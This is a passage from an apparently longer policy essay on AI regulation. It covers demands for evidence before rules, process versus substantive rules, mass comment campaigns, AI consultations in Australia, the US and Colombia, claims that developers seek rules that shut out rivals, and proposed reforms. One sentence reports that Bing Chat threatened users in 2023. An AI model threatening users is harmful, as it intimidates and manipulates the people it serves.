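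Casper and colleagues answer that the available evidence is biased, so a government that relies on it will neglect some risks. Companies choose what to disclose. After Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers they notice, because the documents could be used against them in court. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, and a good record can be misleading, as it was for the space shuttle *Challenger*, which was destroyed on its tenth launch after nine successful flights.

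They also compare today's calls for evidence with the tobacco industry's. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". This comparison is the weaker part of their reply because they chose cases in which the danger turned out to be real, and a fair history would also count false alarms.

Casper and colleagues also complain about *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, an article that asked for strong evidence before governments commit to strict rules. The article did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had ties to companies, including Meta. Readers should have been told, but those ties don't make the argument wrong. Its lead author, Rishi Bommasani, also worked on California's expert report and the European code, so a request for strong evidence isn't always an excuse for having no rules.

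Casper and colleagues' most useful point is the distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive rules, such as a ban on releasing a dangerous model, limit what developers may do with their systems. Process rules, such as a duty to register large models, document tests or report incidents, govern how developers go about it. Casper and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce evidence. They list 15 process measures. By their count, as of February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine and the United States one, a government testing institute.

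This is a strong reply to the demand for evidence. A testing requirement is a process rule, so by this reasoning Anthropic had the order backwards in 2025, when it wanted evidence of critical risks to come first. The Commerce Department's abandoned reporting rule would have gathered this kind of information. SB 53 consists mostly of process rules, which may be why it became law and SB 1047 did not.

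The argument doesn't work equally well for all 15 measures. Casper and colleagues call the harm from a badly drawn registration threshold "practically negligible", since some companies would just do extra paperwork. That is plausible for registration but less so for independent risk assessments, which need expensive specialists who are in short supply. The EU's evaluation unit is also small, so there is a real danger that reports will go unread and do little good. Nor do Casper and colleagues say how much evidence would justify a ban, so the two sides could agree on every process rule and still have the same argument a few years later.

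### What happens when thousands of people comment?

If developers hold the technical evidence, safety groups might try to win with public support. Research suggests that mass comment campaigns, in which an organisation gets many people to send nearly identical letters, seldom work directly.

Steven Balla and colleagues studied campaigns aimed at EPA rules proposed between 2012 and 2016. A co-author's summary for the GW Regulatory Studies Center compares 720 campaigns with 417 comments that companies and organisations wrote themselves. The EPA acknowledged 81 percent of the campaigns and 79 percent of the organisations' comments, but it cited an organisation's comment 14 times on average and a campaign three times. The researchers then compared commenters' requests with the EPA's changes on five points, such as deadlines and which businesses the rule covered. The changes matched 42 percent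 of the organisations' requests and 26 percent of the campaigns' requests.

The campaign letters averaged 223 words, which left little room for evidence. But length and form may not explain the whole gap. Most campaigns by supporters of regulation wanted stricter rules, while regulated businesses wanted lighter duties or later deadlines. The EPA may have found the businesses' requests easier to grant, whatever form they came in.

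In *Policy Influence*, Devin Judge-Lord argues that it makes little sense to ask whether technical comments or form letters have more influence when both serve the same goal. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, has lawyers who write long technical comments and a digital team that organises form letters. Judge-Lord instead asks whether a whole coalition does better when it also runs a campaign, and finds little evidence that it does. Groups may choose to run campaigns when they already expect to win or lose, which would make any effect hard to see. Campaigns seem to bring in members of Congress, but those members side more often with business coalitions.

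Agencies also have a legal reason to discount the number of comments. After one set of campaigns, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau wrote that it "must base its determinations in rulemaking on the facts and the law". An RFI leaves officials freer to consider public opinion, but letters are a poor measure of it. Judge-Lord's *Public Pressure* finds that 100 organisations mobilised over 80 percent of all public comments on federal rules. Most of these organisations were public interest groups, and fake grassroots campaigns were rare. A large count therefore shows which issues a few big organisations chose to campaign on. An official who had set priorities by the number of comments on the Action Plan would have concentrated on copyright and given catastrophic risk even less attention.

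Governments that consult the public on AI have also made little effort to hear from a wide range of people. Aaronson and Moreno compared the NTIA's consultation on open models with one in Australia and one in Colombia:

| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to comment | About nine weeks | About five weeks | Nine days |
| Submissions | 510 | 326 | 73 |
| Largest group | Individuals | Individuals | Academics |
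| Official account of what comments changed | Partial | None | General claims only |

The NTIA asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most commenters answered only a few. Colombia's ministry published its final plan six days after comments closed. It told Aaronson and Moreno that it had carefully analysed the comments and used the relevant ones, but the plan did not identify any resulting changes. Australia held roundtables and an online town hall, then published a response that linked some of its decisions to commenters' requests. For example, it set up a temporary group of experts to design safeguards after commenters called for specialised oversight.

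Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was responsive. That seems too harsh on Australia, which did what many commenters wanted and explained why. It may also be too harsh on the United States, where the outcome seemed to suit most commenters. The better-supported criticism is that Americans and Colombians couldn't find out whether their comments had mattered. Many people elsewhere also doubt that commenting makes a difference. Aaronson and Moreno cite an OECD finding that only 32 percent of people in its member countries thought their government was likely to adopt views expressed in a consultation.

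### Do safety rules protect the companies that ask for them?

Some of the most detailed safety-critical positions come from developers, although this comparison has so far set safety against industry. Anthropic and OpenAI both proposed compulsory testing in 2026. Not everyone outside industry puts catastrophic risk first, either. The Center for Democracy and Technology thought the first draft of the European code put too much emphasis on theoretical dangers. A government that makes testing compulsory may be doing what safety groups want, what a large developer wants, or both.

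Critics suspect the developers' motives. ABC News reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, dismissed calls for an AI slowdown as fearmongering from the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Cohere's Aidan Gomez makes the more specific charge that the large American labs are forming a "cartel". On this view, leading developers stress the danger because the resulting rules will keep out smaller competitors.

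Safety rules can favor the largest developers even when everyone means well, because some compliance costs are fixed. Suppose a testing rule costs each developer $20 million a year. That is 0.2 percent of revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion, but 20 percent for one that earns $100 million. To address this, Anthropic has proposed exempting most small developers, and SB 53 also has such an exemption in some form. With a threshold of $500 million, the small developer would pay nothing, but a rival that had just grown past the threshold would pay 4 percent of its revenue, twenty times the leader's share. The exemption therefore protects start-ups better than it protects the mid-sized companies most likely to challenge the leaders.

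Smaller companies that are exempt from the rule could still suffer if customers come to expect every developer to follow standards that the largest ones designed for themselves. This is closer to Gomez's complaint.

Several kinds of evidence could help to tell self-interest from concern:

- **Exemptions.** A company that wants to shut out rivals has reason to oppose exemptions for them, or to lobby quietly for a lower threshold.
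- **Costs to itself.** Support for a rule is more convincing if it would hurt the company more than its competitors. Anthropic's request for limits on exporting model weights fails this test, because the burden would have fallen mostly on rivals such as Meta.
- **Conduct without a rule.** OpenAI's reported pause in training is one example. A long pause while competitors continued would be hard to explain as a way of excluding them.
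- **Private requests.** Notes of meetings or draft wording could show whether a company asked officials for the same thing that it asked for in public.
- **What happens next.** If fewer developers enter the market or grow past the threshold after a law takes effect, the charge gains support. California's law has applied only since January 2026, and so few companies are near the threshold that a clear answer may take years.

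Even good evidence that a rule's supporters are self-interested would not show that the rule was bad. A testing requirement could raise a rival's costs and also catch a dangerous model. Whoever proposes a rule, officials should ask what it would do for safety and whether a cheaper version would work as well. They should judge the positions of Sacks and Andreessen Horowitz the same way, since venture capitalists also have money at stake.

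### Which remedies are likely to help?

Reformers have proposed ways to make consultations fairer, but the evidence for them is mostly indirect.

Governments could pay for legal and technical help for groups that can't afford it. The need seems real. The Center for Progressive Reform examined more than 52,000 comments on five energy and climate rules and described participation as "two-tiered". Two of its staff, Holm and Goodwin (2025), propose technical assistance, and the EPA (2023) told staff in a policy on public involvement to consider offering technical or financial help. Better drafting might well help, since technical and legal sophistication seemed to explain much of wealthier commenters' success on banking rules, but Du's results are evidence against this. An agency could test it fairly cheaply by offering help to a randomly chosen half of the groups that applied, then comparing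 the results.

Help with drafting would be less useful to safety groups on catastrophic risk than on most subjects, because a lawyer can't supply test results from an unreleased model. The groups would also need access to models or to reports from independent evaluators. This is another reason to prefer process rules, which could put some of that information on the public record.

A published log of what officials changed, and why, would help outsiders see who influenced the changes. Officials can do this even for documents that aren't binding rules. The EPA (2024), for example, answered comments on its public engagement policy point by point, and Australia did something similar in its response on AI. In California, a log could have shown which opponents got the audits removed from SB 53.

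The log would have to list each change and its source, so that officials must also disclose changes that came from a private meeting or the White House. If it listed comments and replies instead, officials could cite many letters that changed nothing, as Love found in federal rulemaking. A log of changes would make influence easier to detect, but it would not make influence more equal, and officials could still give a polite reason instead of the real one.

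The evidence for disclosing meetings is stronger, because much of the influence on both transportation rules and AI policy seems to come through private contact. Researchers could study lobbying during White House review because the White House publishes a record of its meetings with outsiders. But industry groups kept lobbying there even though their visits were public, so disclosure has limits as a remedy. It would help more if it covered the period before a rule is proposed and included any draft wording that companies supplied.

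The most ambitious proposal is a duty to respond to comments on requests for information. It would have forced the White House to explain why it rejected compulsory testing. Experience with rulemaking suggests that such a duty would lead to more explanations than policy changes. In Shapiro's data, agencies answered legal objections at length but rejected most of them.

The work would be manageable if officials answered each issue once, no matter how many people raised it. Shapiro found about 59 issues per rule, so replies of about 200 words each would total around 12,000 words. A duty to answer every letter would take much more work and would reward companies that can afford to send long ones. Officials might also consult less if they had to answer more. In *Access Denied*, Minovi (2025) counted about 600 final rules from six US science agencies in the first half year of President Trump's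 second term and found that 182 had skipped notice and comment. An agency that wants to avoid answering could skip an RFI more easily, since no law requires one.

Changing what an agency has to consider may work better than changing how it handles comments. Judge-Lord (2022), in *Making Policy About Distributive Justice*, compared 13,179 pairs of draft and final rules from 40 US agencies. When groups argued that a rule treated some communities unfairly, the final version more often changed to address the problem. Judge-Lord takes the results as support for the theory that an agency's institutions affect which arguments it is receptive to. If the same holds for AI, a safety group would get further with an agency that has a legal duty to assess catastrophic risk, because the group's comment would concern something the agency already had to decide.
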